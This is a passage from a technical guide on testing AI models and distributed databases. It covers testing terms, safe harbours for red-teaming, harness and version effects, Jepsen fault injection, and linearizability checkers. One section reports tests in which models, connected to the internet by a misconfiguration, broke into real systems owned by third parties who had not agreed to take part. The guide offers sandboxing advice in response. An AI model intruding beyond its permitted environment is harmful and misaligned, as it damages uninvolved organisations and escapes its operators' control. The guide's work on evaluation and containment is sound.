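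An evaluator testing whether a model can solve mathematics problems will seldom run into these rules, apart from the one on automatic extraction. For that kind of test, the evaluator can use the paid programming interface (the API), which OpenAI offers for automated use under separate terms. Safety claims are harder to test, because finding out whether a model resists misuse requires someone to try to misuse it, and that can break the rule against bypassing safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement has the same rule and allows the company to suspend customers who break it, sometimes without notice. A database vendor that disliked a test could complain or sue, but it could not disable the tester's copy.

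The terms are also hard to interpret. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails, but some were much more specific than others. Researchers whose work falls near the limit of what the terms allow have to guess what the company meant, and the company can change the terms later.

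In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. Longpre and colleagues add, in a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

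Developers have been slow to adopt safe harbours. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), a security company that connects businesses with outside researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. Adoption is voluntary, so an evaluator should check whether the developer has adopted it and whether the developer's promise covers account suspension as well as lawsuits. If the developer hasn't adopted it, the safest course is to get written permission before the test, although this has the drawback of letting developers choose who tests them.

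### Versions that an outsider cannot pin

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, and an outsider can download such an open-weight model and keep its version fixed, as with a database. Most leading models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The evaluator sends requests to a model name and cannot see what system answers them.

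Under its business agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically and must give notice only if an update materially reduces what they do. A model could therefore become more or less cautious during a test. Some developers offer dated versions of their models, which help, but the developer still decides when to retire them. Once a version is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check whether the evaluator made a mistake.

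An evaluator can limit the problems caused by changes to a model by recording its exact name, the date, every setting and the full text of every answer. Running the same small set of prompts at the beginning and end of the test also helps. If the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain, the evaluator may have tested two different systems.

Sometimes the version under test is not the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and reported a high rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The model on the site was an experimental version adapted for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned. That version ranked second, but the one people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected, and changed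 the policy. Database testers avoid this problem by downloading the product themselves instead of accepting a copy prepared by the vendor, and evaluators of open-weight models can do the same.

### The harness as a setting

The harness affects AI results much as the flush interval affects NATS. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 percentage points. In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, but the choice of harness still changed its score by almost 30 points.

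Which score matters depends on the claim. A company that plans to use OpenAI's own tools will care about the adapted setup, if customers can get it. Someone comparing models from several developers needs to use the same harness for all of them. If the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest harness available, because a weak one could make a dangerous model look harmless and an attacker may build a strong one too.

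The harness is often only one of several differences between two results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose creation OpenAI had funded. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing time, or a different set of problems. The benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had previewed in December.

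Nobody outside the company could separate these causes, so the lower figure did not disprove the higher one. It did show that customers should not expect 25% from the product they could buy. OpenAI could have made the comparison much easier by publishing the harness, computing budget, problem list and exact version with the score.

### Testing whether a provider serves the right model

Many companies host open-weight models and charge for access. A host can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with less precision), and it can make mistakes in the software that runs the model. Either may change the model's answers, even though the host still offers it under the same name. Anyone with enough computing power can compare a hosted open-weight model with the original, but customers of a closed model can only trust its developer.

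Comparing single answers isn't enough, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The tester runs the published weights to collect reference answers, sends the same prompts to the host, and calculates how similar the answers are, position by position. If *k* is the similarity of two answers, *x* and *x′* are reference answers and *y* and *y′* come from the host, the test estimates

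*D* = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average over many pairs. If the host runs the same model, a reference answer is on average as similar to a host's answer as it is to another reference answer, and *D* is zero apart from chance variation. A larger *D* means that the two sources differ. To see how large *D* could become by chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

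With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the changes the researchers tried, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. They then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm, chance would explain only one or two of the eleven.

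A difference means that a test of one service may not apply to another with the same model name. It does not prove that a host was dishonest or that its answers were worse. Evaluators have no reference weights for a closed model, but they can compare this month's answers with last month's. The comparison can reveal a change, but not which version the developer originally described.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has a more practical way to check hosts. Its Kimi Vendor Verifier concentrates on tool calls, which an AI agent makes to use outside programs. In results from September 2025, Moonshot's own service made 522 tool calls in response to 2,000 requests, all in the correct format. Several other hosts made a similar number, but one made only 94. Another made 545, of which 42 had the wrong format. A customer who built an agent on the host that made only 94 calls would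 probably conclude that the model was poor at using tools, when the fault lay with the host's service.

Moonshot has an interest in protecting its models' reputation, but it publishes the tool, so others can repeat the check. A host could still cheat by recognising the test requests and sending them to a better copy of the model. Mixing test requests with ordinary traffic makes this harder.

Depending on their exact wording, a host's terms could also prevent customers from publishing a check on whether they got the model they paid for. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that the host Fireworks AI forbids competitive benchmarking, and its *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* lists a clause of that kind for Luma AI, which makes video models.

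### Keeping the model inside the test

A database under test may lose all its records, but it will not damage other computers, so its tester mainly has to make sure that the nemesis cuts the right network. AI agents, however, can run commands and send requests to other machines, and some tests require this. For example, evaluators test whether a model can break into computer systems by telling it to attack imitation targets.

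*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes tests in which models were supposed to be working in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models entered real systems belonging to other organisations, which had not agreed to take part. An evaluator who makes the same mistake could harm third parties and face legal trouble that no safe harbour from the developer would cover, because the developer cannot give permission on behalf of someone else.

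The evaluator should block outgoing connections in the network itself, because telling a model that its surroundings are simulated is clearly not a sufficient barrier. Before the model starts, the evaluator should test the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. If a test needs internet access, a short list of permitted addresses is safer than an open connection. The environment should contain no working passwords for real accounts. Someone also needs to watch the traffic during the run, be able to stop the run at once, and have a plan for informing the owners of any system the model reaches.

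## Running a database under load while injecting faults

Once the tester has chosen the version and settings, a computer outside the cluster, called the control node, runs the rest of the test. It logs in to the database machines (five by default, named n1 to n5), installs the software and starts it. It also starts clients, each of which sends one request at a time and waits for the answer. The generator passes its random requests to the clients and signals the nemesis when to cause a fault. The history records every call, return and fault. Jepsen warns users against running tests on production machines, because a test may change their clocks or kill their programs.

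Some requests get no answer within the client's time limit. Jepsen's *Refining Tests*, part of a tutorial on writing tests, explains that an unanswered write might still take effect at any later time, so it stays open in the history until the end of the run. A read changes nothing, so the test can count an unanswered one as failed.

### One partition, second by second

Jepsen's *Adding a Set Test*, from the same tutorial, prints the log of a short run from February 2018. Ten clients added whole numbers to a set in etcd 3.1.5, with one partition scheduled halfway through. Times count from the first request:

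| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | A client asks etcd to add 0 |
| 0.03 | etcd acknowledges the write |
| About 5 | The nemesis is due to cut the network into two random groups |
| About 10 | The generator stops issuing additions |
| 13.9 | The nemesis begins to restore the network |
| 14.1 | The network is whole again, and the test waits ten seconds |
| 24.1 | A client reads the set and gets every number from 0 to 55 |
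| 36.5 | The checker reports that no acknowledged write is missing |

The ten-second wait gives the nodes time to reconnect. A client that read the set too early might get an old copy, and the test would then report recent additions as lost. Clients in this test wait up to five seconds for an answer, which probably explains why the repair began almost four seconds after the additions stopped.

One run with one partition is weak evidence. The same version of etcd failed another test in the tutorial. In Jepsen's *Introducing Faults*, clients read and changed a single value while the network alternated between five seconds of normal operation and five seconds of partition. Kingsbury shortened the gap between requests from about a second to a fiftieth of a second and ran the test several times. In some runs, a client read 3 when the only legal value was 4. etcd had returned the local copy from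 the node that received the request, which could be out of date during a partition. The error disappeared when Kingsbury switched on a setting that makes a majority of nodes confirm each read.

### Which faults to inject

Jepsen's built-in faults fall into six groups. Most of the examples below come from a summary of Jepsen's earlier reports by PingCAP, the company behind the database TiDB, but the NATS example comes from Jepsen itself. In a split-brain, two parts of a cluster each act as if they were the whole database.

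| Fault | What the nemesis does | A problem it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Blocks messages between groups of nodes | Hazelcast 3.8.3: two programs could hold the same lock |
| Crash | Kills the database program on some nodes | Dgraph 1.0.2: lost writes |
| Pause | Freezes the program, then lets it continue | Aerospike 3.99.0.3: lost committed updates |
| Clock error | Moves a node's clock or changes its speed | FaunaDB 2.5.4: reduced availability |
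| File damage | Flips bits, shortens files or discards data not yet flushed | NATS 2.12.1: lost data and lasting split-brain |
| Membership change | Adds or removes nodes, often during a partition | RethinkDB 2.2.3: split-brain that an operator had to repair by hand |

Jepsen can partition a cluster by cutting off one node, splitting the nodes into random groups, or leaving one node as a bridge that still reaches both sides. In a five-node cluster with a bridge, each side can count three nodes including the bridge, which is a majority. In 2014 this allowed Elasticsearch, a search engine, to elect two leaders at once and lose many acknowledged writes.

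*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on which partitions matter. It covers 136 failures in 25 widely used systems. The researchers took 88 from the systems' public bug trackers and 16 from Jepsen's reports, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool, NEAT.

Isolating a single node was enough to cause 88% of the failures, and 83% needed no more than three further events, such as a write followed by a read. A five-node cluster could reproduce all 136 failures, and a three-node cluster could reproduce 83%. Only 36% required clients to use both sides of the partition, so a vendor can't prevent most of these failures by shutting clients out of the smaller side. In 90% of cases the client received no error or warning, which made the failures hard for users to notice. The study classes about four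 in five as catastrophic, meaning that they broke one of the system's guarantees or crashed it.

Partial partitions, in which some nodes can still reach both sides, caused 29% of the failures. In one, a MongoDB cluster had two full nodes, A and B, and an arbiter, a process that only votes in elections. A and B lost contact with each other, but both could still reach the arbiter. B won an election with the arbiter's vote, and A stepped down. A then received no messages from B, so it called another election and won, and leadership kept switching between them until the network recovered. MongoDB accepts no requests during an election, so the cluster was unavailable for much of that time. Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues later examined this type of fault in 13 systems and traced most of the failures to design flaws (*Partial Network Partitioning*, 2022).

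These percentages probably make partition bugs look simpler than they are. People are more likely to report and explain a failure they can reproduce, and NEAT's own tests were short scripts on three database nodes. The study also left out low-priority bugs and any failure that a crashed node alone could cause. It's a good guide to where to start testing, but undiscovered bugs may well take longer sequences of events to trigger.

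### How long, how many, and under what load

A fault has to outlast the database's own time limits to expose some problems. In Aerospike, for example, pauses and clock errors of more than 27 seconds could cause the loss of committed updates. At startup, TiKV, the storage layer of TiDB, tried for up to 60 seconds to connect to the service that coordinates its cluster, and did not retry after that. With its default settings, Elasticsearch took about 90 seconds to re-form a cluster after a partition. The tutorial's five-second faults would have missed the first two problems and never given Elasticsearch time to re-form its cluster. Other bugs occur in the few seconds before an isolated leader steps down, and short faults can expose them, so a good schedule varies the length of its faults.

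The tester also chooses how many nodes to hit. Jepsen's documentation on cljdoc lists options such as one node, a minority, a majority, or all the primaries. Combinations of faults can find bugs that single faults miss. In NATS, for example, one power failure could destroy acknowledged messages if it coincided with a pause or a partition. But a nemesis that keeps most of the cluster down most of the time makes the test easier to pass, because a database that rejects every request returns no wrong results.

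In Jepsen's 2018 report on the graph database Dgraph, the testers started with a healthy cluster, gradually added partitions, crashes and movements of data between groups of nodes, and finally mixed these at random with different intervals. This order is sensible because if a new anomaly appears when the tester adds one kind of fault, that fault is an obvious place to look for the cause.

Requests need to continue while the fault heals, because recovery is complicated. The nodes have to agree on a leader, compare their data and discard or merge what conflicts. Alquraan and colleagues describe a bug in Cassandra, another database, that occurs only at this stage. When a partition isolates one copy of the data, a stand-in node collects the writes meant for that copy. The failure occurs if a second partition starts just as the stand-in begins to pass them on after the network heals. A test that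 stopped the load at the first partition would leave the stand-in with almost nothing to pass on. Across the study, 21% of the failures caused damage that remained after the network recovered.

### Why random faults find bugs

Random testing can be effective at finding partition bugs, even though a cluster can break in a great many ways. *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?* (Majumdar and Niksic, 2018) explains the mathematical reason. Many of the bugs Jepsen found depend on the positions of only two or three nodes, and a random partition has a good chance of putting those nodes in the positions that trigger the bug.

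One example is Chronos, a program that starts jobs at scheduled times and relies on the coordination service ZooKeeper. Both ran on the same five nodes, and each had a leader. When a partition separated the two leaders, Chronos sometimes failed to reconnect properly afterwards and never started another job. The tester doesn't know in advance which nodes will be the leaders, so the test should separate every pair of nodes at least once.

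Five nodes make 10 pairs, and there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to split them into two groups. A given pair is on opposite sides in 8 of the 15, because each of the other three nodes can go to either side (2³ = 8). A random split therefore misses the pair with probability 7/15, and *N* independent splits all miss it with probability (7/15)ᴺ. The chance of missing at least one pair can't be larger than the sum over all ten:

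P(some pair never separated) ≤ 10 × (7/15)ᴺ.

For *N* = 6, the right-hand side is about 0.10, so six random partitions separate every pair with probability almost 90%. Majumdar and Niksic give at least 80% because they use a slightly looser bound that works for clusters of any size.

The same argument applies to any list of *m* situations that a test should cover. If each random test covers a given situation with probability at least *p*, the chance of missing one after *N* tests is at most *m*(1 − *p*)ᴺ. To keep this below ε, it is enough to run

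*N* ≥ (ln *m* − ln ε) / *p*

tests. The number of situations enters only through its logarithm, so *N* grows slowly. A cluster of 100 nodes can split in two in more than 10²⁹ ways, yet 15 random partitions separate every pair with a probability of at least 80%.

A tester could do even better by choosing the partitions deliberately. If the five nodes are numbered 001 to 101 in binary, three partitions are enough to separate every pair. Each partition splits the nodes by one digit, with the zeros on one side and the ones on the other. Any two nodes differ in at least one digit, so at least one partition separates them.

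Triggering a bug often takes specific requests as well as the right partition. In an early version of etcd, a leader stuck in the smaller group could return an old value after the larger group had elected a new leader and accepted a new value. Majumdar and Niksic consider a simplified test that randomly partitions five nodes into groups of two and three, then sends two random requests. Each request is a read, a write of 0 or a write of 1, sent to one of the five nodes, so there are 15 possible requests. The leader is in the smaller group with probability 2/5, the necessary write reaches the larger group with probability 3/15, and a read reaches the smaller group with probability 2/15. All three happen with probability 4/375, or about 1 in 94. By the formula above, about 302 attempts give at least an 80% chance of covering this case for every possible leader.

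A real run sends many more than two requests during each partition. At 100 requests a second, a five-second partition includes 500 requests, and the necessary write and read will very probably be among them. Heavy load therefore reduces the number of partitions a tester needs.

The theorem guarantees only that the test will reach certain situations. The test can still miss a bug that also depends on rare timing inside one node. Majumdar and Niksic also show that some kinds of testing, such as covering the possible orders of events in a program with many threads, can't be done with a comparably small set of tests. They chose their situations by studying bugs that Jepsen had already found, so random testing was bound to do well on those bugs, and we can't tell from them how many others it misses.

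### Runs that pass for the wrong reason

A run can finish without an anomaly because the fault never happened or was too brief to have an effect. Containers don't have their own clocks, so testers generally can't use them to test clock errors. A nemesis can skip a fault because its selection rule picked no node, or time out before it completes the command. A partition may also end before the nodes detect it. The tester should therefore look for the fault's effects as well as its entry in the history. For instance, the database's logs should show a new election after a partition isolates the leader. Evaluators who make an AI agent's tool calls fail need a similar check, because the agent may never have called the tool.

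The developer of Vitastor, a storage system, had several other problems while testing Antietcd, a small replacement for etcd. Vitastor's *Small, but with transaction isolation* (2026) describes a test that kept running the old code after the developer had changed it, because Jepsen had stored the earlier download on the nodes. A tester who didn't notice could easily report that a fix had failed or that a new version was safe.

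Too little concurrency hid a real bug in the same project. Antietcd had a flaw that let clients see changes the cluster later discarded, but it passed two demanding transaction tests with about 100 operations in progress at once. Those tests would have needed about 200 to reveal the flaw. The developer first found it with a different test, in which clients were notified of every change. Jepsen's tutorial starts with five client threads and later uses 100, spread over ten separate values.

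Clients can also get stuck. A Jepsen client typically connects to one node, and if the nemesis disables that node, the client's requests can't finish. One of the Antietcd tests froze because clients kept retrying such requests while the test waited for them to finish before repairing the cluster. A slowdown is harder to notice than a freeze. A client with a five-second time limit may complete only one request during a five-second partition, and the run will look normal even though part of the load has almost stopped. Connecting every client to the same node is also a mistake, because the test then can't find bugs that require requests on both sides of a partition.

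One good way to check that a test can catch bugs is to run it on a configuration with a known bug. The tutorial's etcd test should sometimes fail when nodes may answer reads from their local copies. If it never does, the tester should raise the load or change the faults before trusting a pass on the stricter setting.

### Violations that need no fault

Many of the violations in Jepsen's reports occurred on healthy clusters, with no injected faults. RavenDB lost updates, Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL showed long forks, and Bufstream 0.1.0, a message system made by Buf, lost acknowledged writes.

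Dgraph had two such problems. The testers built a simple bank and had several clients try at the same time to create its first account if it didn't exist yet. Dgraph created dozens of copies, because the node in charge of a transaction had left the list of changed records out of a message to another node, which therefore found no conflict. After Dgraph's developers fixed this, clients that added up all the balances still got totals that drifted over time, even though transfers shouldn't change the total, because some reads included only half of a transfer.

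Random concurrent requests and a strict checker would therefore have found some of the bugs credited to fault injection without any faults. Testers who have little time, or who can't cause faults on a hosted service, can still learn a lot by running a heavy load on a healthy cluster. Every set of tests should include such a run for comparison, because an anomaly that is just as common without partitions probably has another cause. Other bugs do need faults. MariaDB Galera Cluster lost updates on healthy nodes, but every loss of committed transactions that Jepsen reported involved crashes, sometimes together with partitions.

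### Replaying a run from a seed

Real machines never repeat a run exactly. Even if the tester sends the same requests and injects the same faults, messages arrive at slightly different times, and each operating system switches between threads at different points. If a bug appears once in 200 runs, its cause is hard to find, and one clean run after a fix is almost no evidence that the fix worked.

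Deterministic simulation removes this variation. A simulator controls the clock, message order, thread switching and every random choice, and derives them all from a starting number called a seed. The same software with the same seed produces the same run, so a developer can replay a failure as often as necessary and examine what happened just before it.

Antithesis sells an environment of this kind. In 2024 it helped Jepsen and Buf find serious errors in Bufstream, and the three companies advertised a demonstration of pausing and rewinding a running cluster. Version 0.3.10 of Jepsen's software, released on 2 December 2025, added support for running tests inside Antithesis. It also lets testers set a seed for Jepsen's own random choices, but on ordinary machines the seed fixes only those choices, and the timing inside the cluster still varies.

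Simulation can also save time. When every node is waiting for a 60-second timeout, the simulated clock can skip to the end of it. A tester can also run many simulations in parallel. Skipping ahead doesn't help software that is busy computing, which may run more slowly in simulation than it normally would.

A deterministic simulator has to control everything that could make two runs differ. A vendor can design its database for this from the start, with replaceable components for time, network and storage, as TigerBeetle's developers did. Antithesis instead runs ordinary software inside a deterministic virtual machine, which requires much less redesign. The whole system still has to fit inside the virtual machine, including any outside services it uses, so a customer could not test Amazon RDS this way. A simulator also produces only the faults its designers thought of, while real disks and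 networks can fail in other ways.

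## Checking the recorded results for violations

After the run, the checker uses the history and the consistency model to look for violations. It has no list of correct results because a concurrent test seldom has only one correct outcome. If two clients write different values to the same place at the same time, either write may take effect last, and a client that reads during the writes may correctly get the old value or either new one. The checker therefore looks for an order of operations that the model permits and that would explain every result in the history. If no such order exists, the database has violated the consistency model it claims to provide, even if nobody can tell which result was wrong.

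### Defining linearizability

*Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) formalized the idea that each operation takes effect at one instant between its call and its return.

A history *H* lists calls and returns in the order they happened. One operation precedes another if it returned before the other was called, and two operations are concurrent if neither precedes the other. Let P(*H*) be the set of pairs (*a*, *b*) in which *a* precedes *b*. A history is sequential if no two of its operations are concurrent, and a sequential history is legal if its results obey the rules of the object. The simplest object is a register, which holds one value. Its rule is that every read returns the value of the latest write before it.

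Some operations may have a call but no return. *H* is linearizable if it is possible to add returns for some, all or none of these operations, delete the rest, and get a complete history *C* that matches some legal sequential history *S* in two ways:

1. In *S*, every client makes the same calls as in *C*, in the same order, and gets the same results.
2. P(*C*) ⊆ P(*S*), which means that *S* keeps the order of any two operations that did not overlap.

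### Two reads that no order can explain

Suppose three clients use one register, and the test records these four operations:

| Operation | Called | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1 | 0 | 10 | Acknowledged |
| Write 2 | 5 | 15 | Acknowledged |
| First read | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Second read | 21 | 25 | 2 |

Both writes returned before either read began, so *S* must put them before the reads. It must also put the first read before the second. The writes overlapped, so they can go in either order, which leaves two candidates:

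- Write 1, write 2, first read, second read. The first read should return 2, but it returned 1.
- Write 2, write 1, first read, second read. The first read is now correct, but the second should also return 1, and it returned 2.

Neither order works, so the history is not linearizable. It would be linearizable if either read were removed. A simpler program that checked only whether each read returned a recently written value would pass both reads.

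Now suppose write 2 never got an answer and its client gave up at time 15. The write may still take effect later, so the checker may add its return at the end of the history. Write 2 then overlaps both reads, and the checker can order the operations as write 1, first read, write 2, second read. Every result is correct in that order, so the history is linearizable.

A test program therefore has to record a timeout as "unknown". If it recorded the write as successful at time 15, the checker would report a violation that might never have happened. Recording it as failed would cause a false alarm, because a failed write should have no effect and the second read would seem to return a value that nobody had written.

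Such mistakes occur in practice. Jepsen's *All Posts*, an archive of its announcements, describes 2024 tests of etcd that showed lost updates and aborted reads (reads of data from a transaction that had failed). Jepsen traced them to jetcd 0.8.2, a Java client library for etcd. The library retried requests improperly, so it could submit a transaction more than once and report a committed transaction as failed. The checker had correctly found the history illegal, but the bug was in the library, not the database. In Aerospike, the mistake was in the database's own code, which could report to clients that an update had definitely failed when it had succeeded.

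A read can be a violation even when the outcome of the write is "unknown". Write 2 began at time 5, so a read that returned 2 at time 3 would be a violation. The 1990 definition of linearizability accidentally allowed such reads. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) showed in *Linearizability: A Typo* that a missing prime mark had exempted unfinished operations from the rule about order. The second condition above includes their correction. They believe the typo didn't invalidate any earlier paper, because readers understood what the definition was meant to say.

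### Searching for a legal order

Jeannette Wing and Chun Gong published a search method in 1993 that many linearizability checkers still build on. Lowe, in *Testing for Linearizability*, describes how it works. The program keeps a simple model of the object, such as a register with its current value, and a list of the operations that it has not yet placed in order. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an operation that could come next, meaning that no other operation left on the list returned before this one was called.
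2. Apply it to the model and compare the model's result with the recorded one.
3. If they agree, remove the operation from the list and go back to step 1. If they differ, try another operation.
4. If no operation fits, undo the most recent choice and try a different one there.

The search succeeds if it places every operation that returned, and fails if it runs out of choices. In the example with two acknowledged writes, the program first places write 1 and write 2, but the first read doesn't fit, so it goes back to the start. It then places write 2, write 1 and the first read, but the second read doesn't fit and no choices remain, so the search fails.

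The check can be slow because there are so many possible orders. Ten concurrent writes can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Lowe found that the method was usually fast because it came across a legal order early, but it sometimes failed to finish after several hours. Histories with violations take especially long to check, since the program must rule out every order before it can report a violation.

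Checking is difficult partly because of the problem itself. *Testing Shared Memories* (Gibbons and Korach, 1997) was the first formal study of how to test whether a shared memory provides the consistency it is supposed to. It proved that checking linearizability is NP-complete even for a register, according to *Efficient Decrease-and-Conquer Linearizability Monitoring* (Lee and Mathur, 2024). Anyone can quickly confirm that a proposed order of operations is legal, but no known method finds a legal order quickly in every case.

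Testers have several ways to keep the search manageable:

**Remembering dead ends.** Different orders often lead to the same situation. After ten concurrent writes of different values, only the last value written affects the rest of the search. Counting every intermediate stage, there are only 5,121 combinations of completed writes and current value, compared with more than 3.6 million orders. Lowe's improved search stores each combination it visits and never explores it twice. Lowe also runs the old and new searches in parallel and stops when either finishes, because the old one is faster when it happens to try a valid order early.

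Herlihy and Wing proved that a history is linearizable if and only if the part of it that concerns each object is linearizable. A checker can therefore split a history of 1,000 operations on ten registers into ten much smaller histories and check each one separately. Serializability doesn't have this property, because a transaction can involve several objects.

To keep histories short, Lowe's example program tests a queue with four workers that perform 200 operations each, then starts again with a new queue, up to 1,000 times.

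Results are easier to check if clients write each value only once. If two clients both write 1, a later read of 1 could have come from either write, and the checker may have to try both possibilities. With unique values, the checker can match each read to its write. Gibbons and Korach showed that checking *n* operations on a register then takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. Lee and Mathur achieved the same for sets, stacks, queues and priority queues, and their program checks a million operations in under a second.

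Timeouts make the results harder to check. When a write times out, its outcome is unknown and it could still take effect later, so the checker must treat it as overlapping every operation that follows. With 20 such writes to one register, there are already more than ten million combinations. Tests with many faults produce many timeouts, so they are also the hardest to check.

Jepsen's main linearizability checker is Knossos. According to *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020), Knossos and a similar tool, Porcupine, use techniques from Wing and Gong and from Lowe. Both can check any object for which the tester can write a model, but Kingsbury and Alvaro report that Knossos often ran out of time or memory after a few hundred transactions. Kingsbury had also tried to check serializability with general-purpose constraint solvers, which became impractical at a little over 100 transactions.

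### Elle: choosing data that reveals the order

Elle, the checker that Kingsbury and Alvaro built instead, avoids most of the search by changing what the clients write. Suppose one transaction sets a register to 1 and another sets it to 2. A later read of 2 shows which transaction wrote that value, but not the order of the two writes, because each write erases the previous value. If the clients add 1 to a counter, a reading of 2 is clearly later than a reading of 1, but the readings don't show which client made which addition. If the clients add unique numbers to a set, a reading of {1, 2} identifies both writers but not their order.

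If every write appends a unique number to a list, a read of the list shows the order of the writes. For example, a read of [2, 1] means the list was first empty, then [2], then [2, 1]. The checker can also look up which transaction appended each number, so one read of a long list can settle the order of hundreds of writes. Many databases have no list type, but a text field of comma-separated numbers works just as well.

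From these reads Elle builds a graph, in which each transaction is a point and each arrow means "must come before". Three kinds of arrow come from the data:

- *Write-write:* one transaction appended a number, and the other appended the next number to the same list.
- *Write-read:* one transaction appended a number, and the other read the list ending in that number.
- *Read-write:* one transaction read a list, and the other appended the next number, which the reader therefore did not see.

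Kingsbury and Alvaro give an example from a real test with two lists, 255 and 256. Transaction T1 read list 255 as [2, 3, 4, 5]. T2 appended 8 to that list. T1 did not see the 8, so it must come before T2. T3 read the list with the 8, so T2 must come before T3. But T3 also appended 4 to list 256, and T1 appended 3 after it, so T3 must come before T1. These requirements form a cycle, T1 → T2 → T3 → T1, so no order can satisfy all of them. A person reading the log would be unlikely to notice, because each transaction looks normal on its own.

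Different consistency models forbid different cycles. Read uncommitted and read committed in this table are isolation levels weaker than snapshot isolation.

| Arrows in the cycle | Example | Weakest model that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Only write-write | Two transactions overwrite each other in opposite orders on two lists | Read uncommitted |
| Write-write and write-read | Two transactions each read the other's change | Read committed |
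| Exactly one read-write | Lost update | Snapshot isolation |
| Several read-write, never two in a row | The long fork in Amazon RDS | Snapshot isolation |
| Two read-write in a row | Write skew, as in the couple's withdrawals | Serializability |

A serializable history has no cycles. To check strict serializability, Elle adds an arrow from one transaction to another if the first finished before the second began. It also checks for problems that don't involve a cycle, such as a read of a number that no transaction wrote, a number that appears twice, or a transaction whose reads omit its own earlier writes.

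Finding cycles is a standard problem with a fast solution. Elle uses an algorithm by Robert Tarjan to find groups of transactions that can all reach one another by following arrows, then searches each group for a short cycle. It prints the cycle with an explanation of each arrow.

The method's main strength is that it should not raise false alarms if the clients recorded the history correctly. Elle draws an arrow only where the reads prove one, so its graph is part of the true graph in every possible account of what the database did. For cycles, however, the proof covers only accounts without more basic faults, such as aborted reads. If the database did return aborted data, the cycle may not be real, but the database has still failed.

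However, Elle can't detect every anomaly, as its documentation states. If no client reads a list after the last few appends, Elle can't determine their order. Transactions that timed out may also leave gaps. The 2020 version also ignored searches such as "everyone named Dikembe", so it couldn't distinguish serializability from the formal definition of Repeatable Read.

Kingsbury and Alvaro compared the speed of Elle and Knossos on histories from a simulated database. Each transaction performed one to five operations, choosing from 100 objects at a time, and each checker had up to 100 seconds on a 24-core machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. With 40 or more concurrent clients, Knossos generally could not finish even 5,000 transactions, while Elle checked hundreds of thousands in tens of seconds. Knossos may have to consider up to *c*! orders for *c* concurrent transactions, which is about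 6 × 10²³ for 24 transactions. Elle's running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the history, and the number of clients made little difference. In *Jepsen 0.3.5*, Kingsbury (2024) announced a further large gain in speed after several months of work.

The comparison is fair for someone deciding how to test a new database, but the two programs solve different problems. Knossos can check histories that Elle's fastest method can't, such as a record of a customer's ordinary traffic, in which values repeat and writes overwrite one another. Elle is fast because the tester controls the clients and can choose operations that make the results easy to check.

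Even with the restriction to lists, Elle found anomalies in all four databases that Kingsbury and Alvaro tested, and most were previously unknown. In TiDB, for example, it found lost updates and other violations of snapshot isolation on healthy clusters. When two transactions conflicted, TiDB applied one transaction's writes again and ignored the conflict. Turning off this retry mechanism revealed a second, undocumented one that was also on by default.

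### MariaDB Galera Cluster: no lost transactions

MariaDB Galera Cluster keeps a copy of a MariaDB database on every node, and every node accepts reads and writes. Jepsen's March 2026 report on the system, which Jepsen wrote without being paid, shows what Elle's output looks like.

According to MariaDB's guide, Galera copies changes instantly to all other nodes, "ensuring no replica lag and no lost transactions". Jepsen found only one reference to the isolation level, under the heading "Transaction size" on a page of tips about converting to Galera. It placed Galera "between Serializable and Repeatable Read". Galera keeps working when a minority of nodes fails, so other pages can't be right that every node must commit a transaction before the client gets a confirmation. If that were true, one failed node would stop the whole cluster.

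Kingsbury ran MariaDB versions 12.1.2 to 12.2.2 on three-node clusters. Clients read lists of numbers and appended to them, with each list stored as text in one row. The tests partitioned the network and paused or killed the database processes.

#### Values that disappeared after a crash

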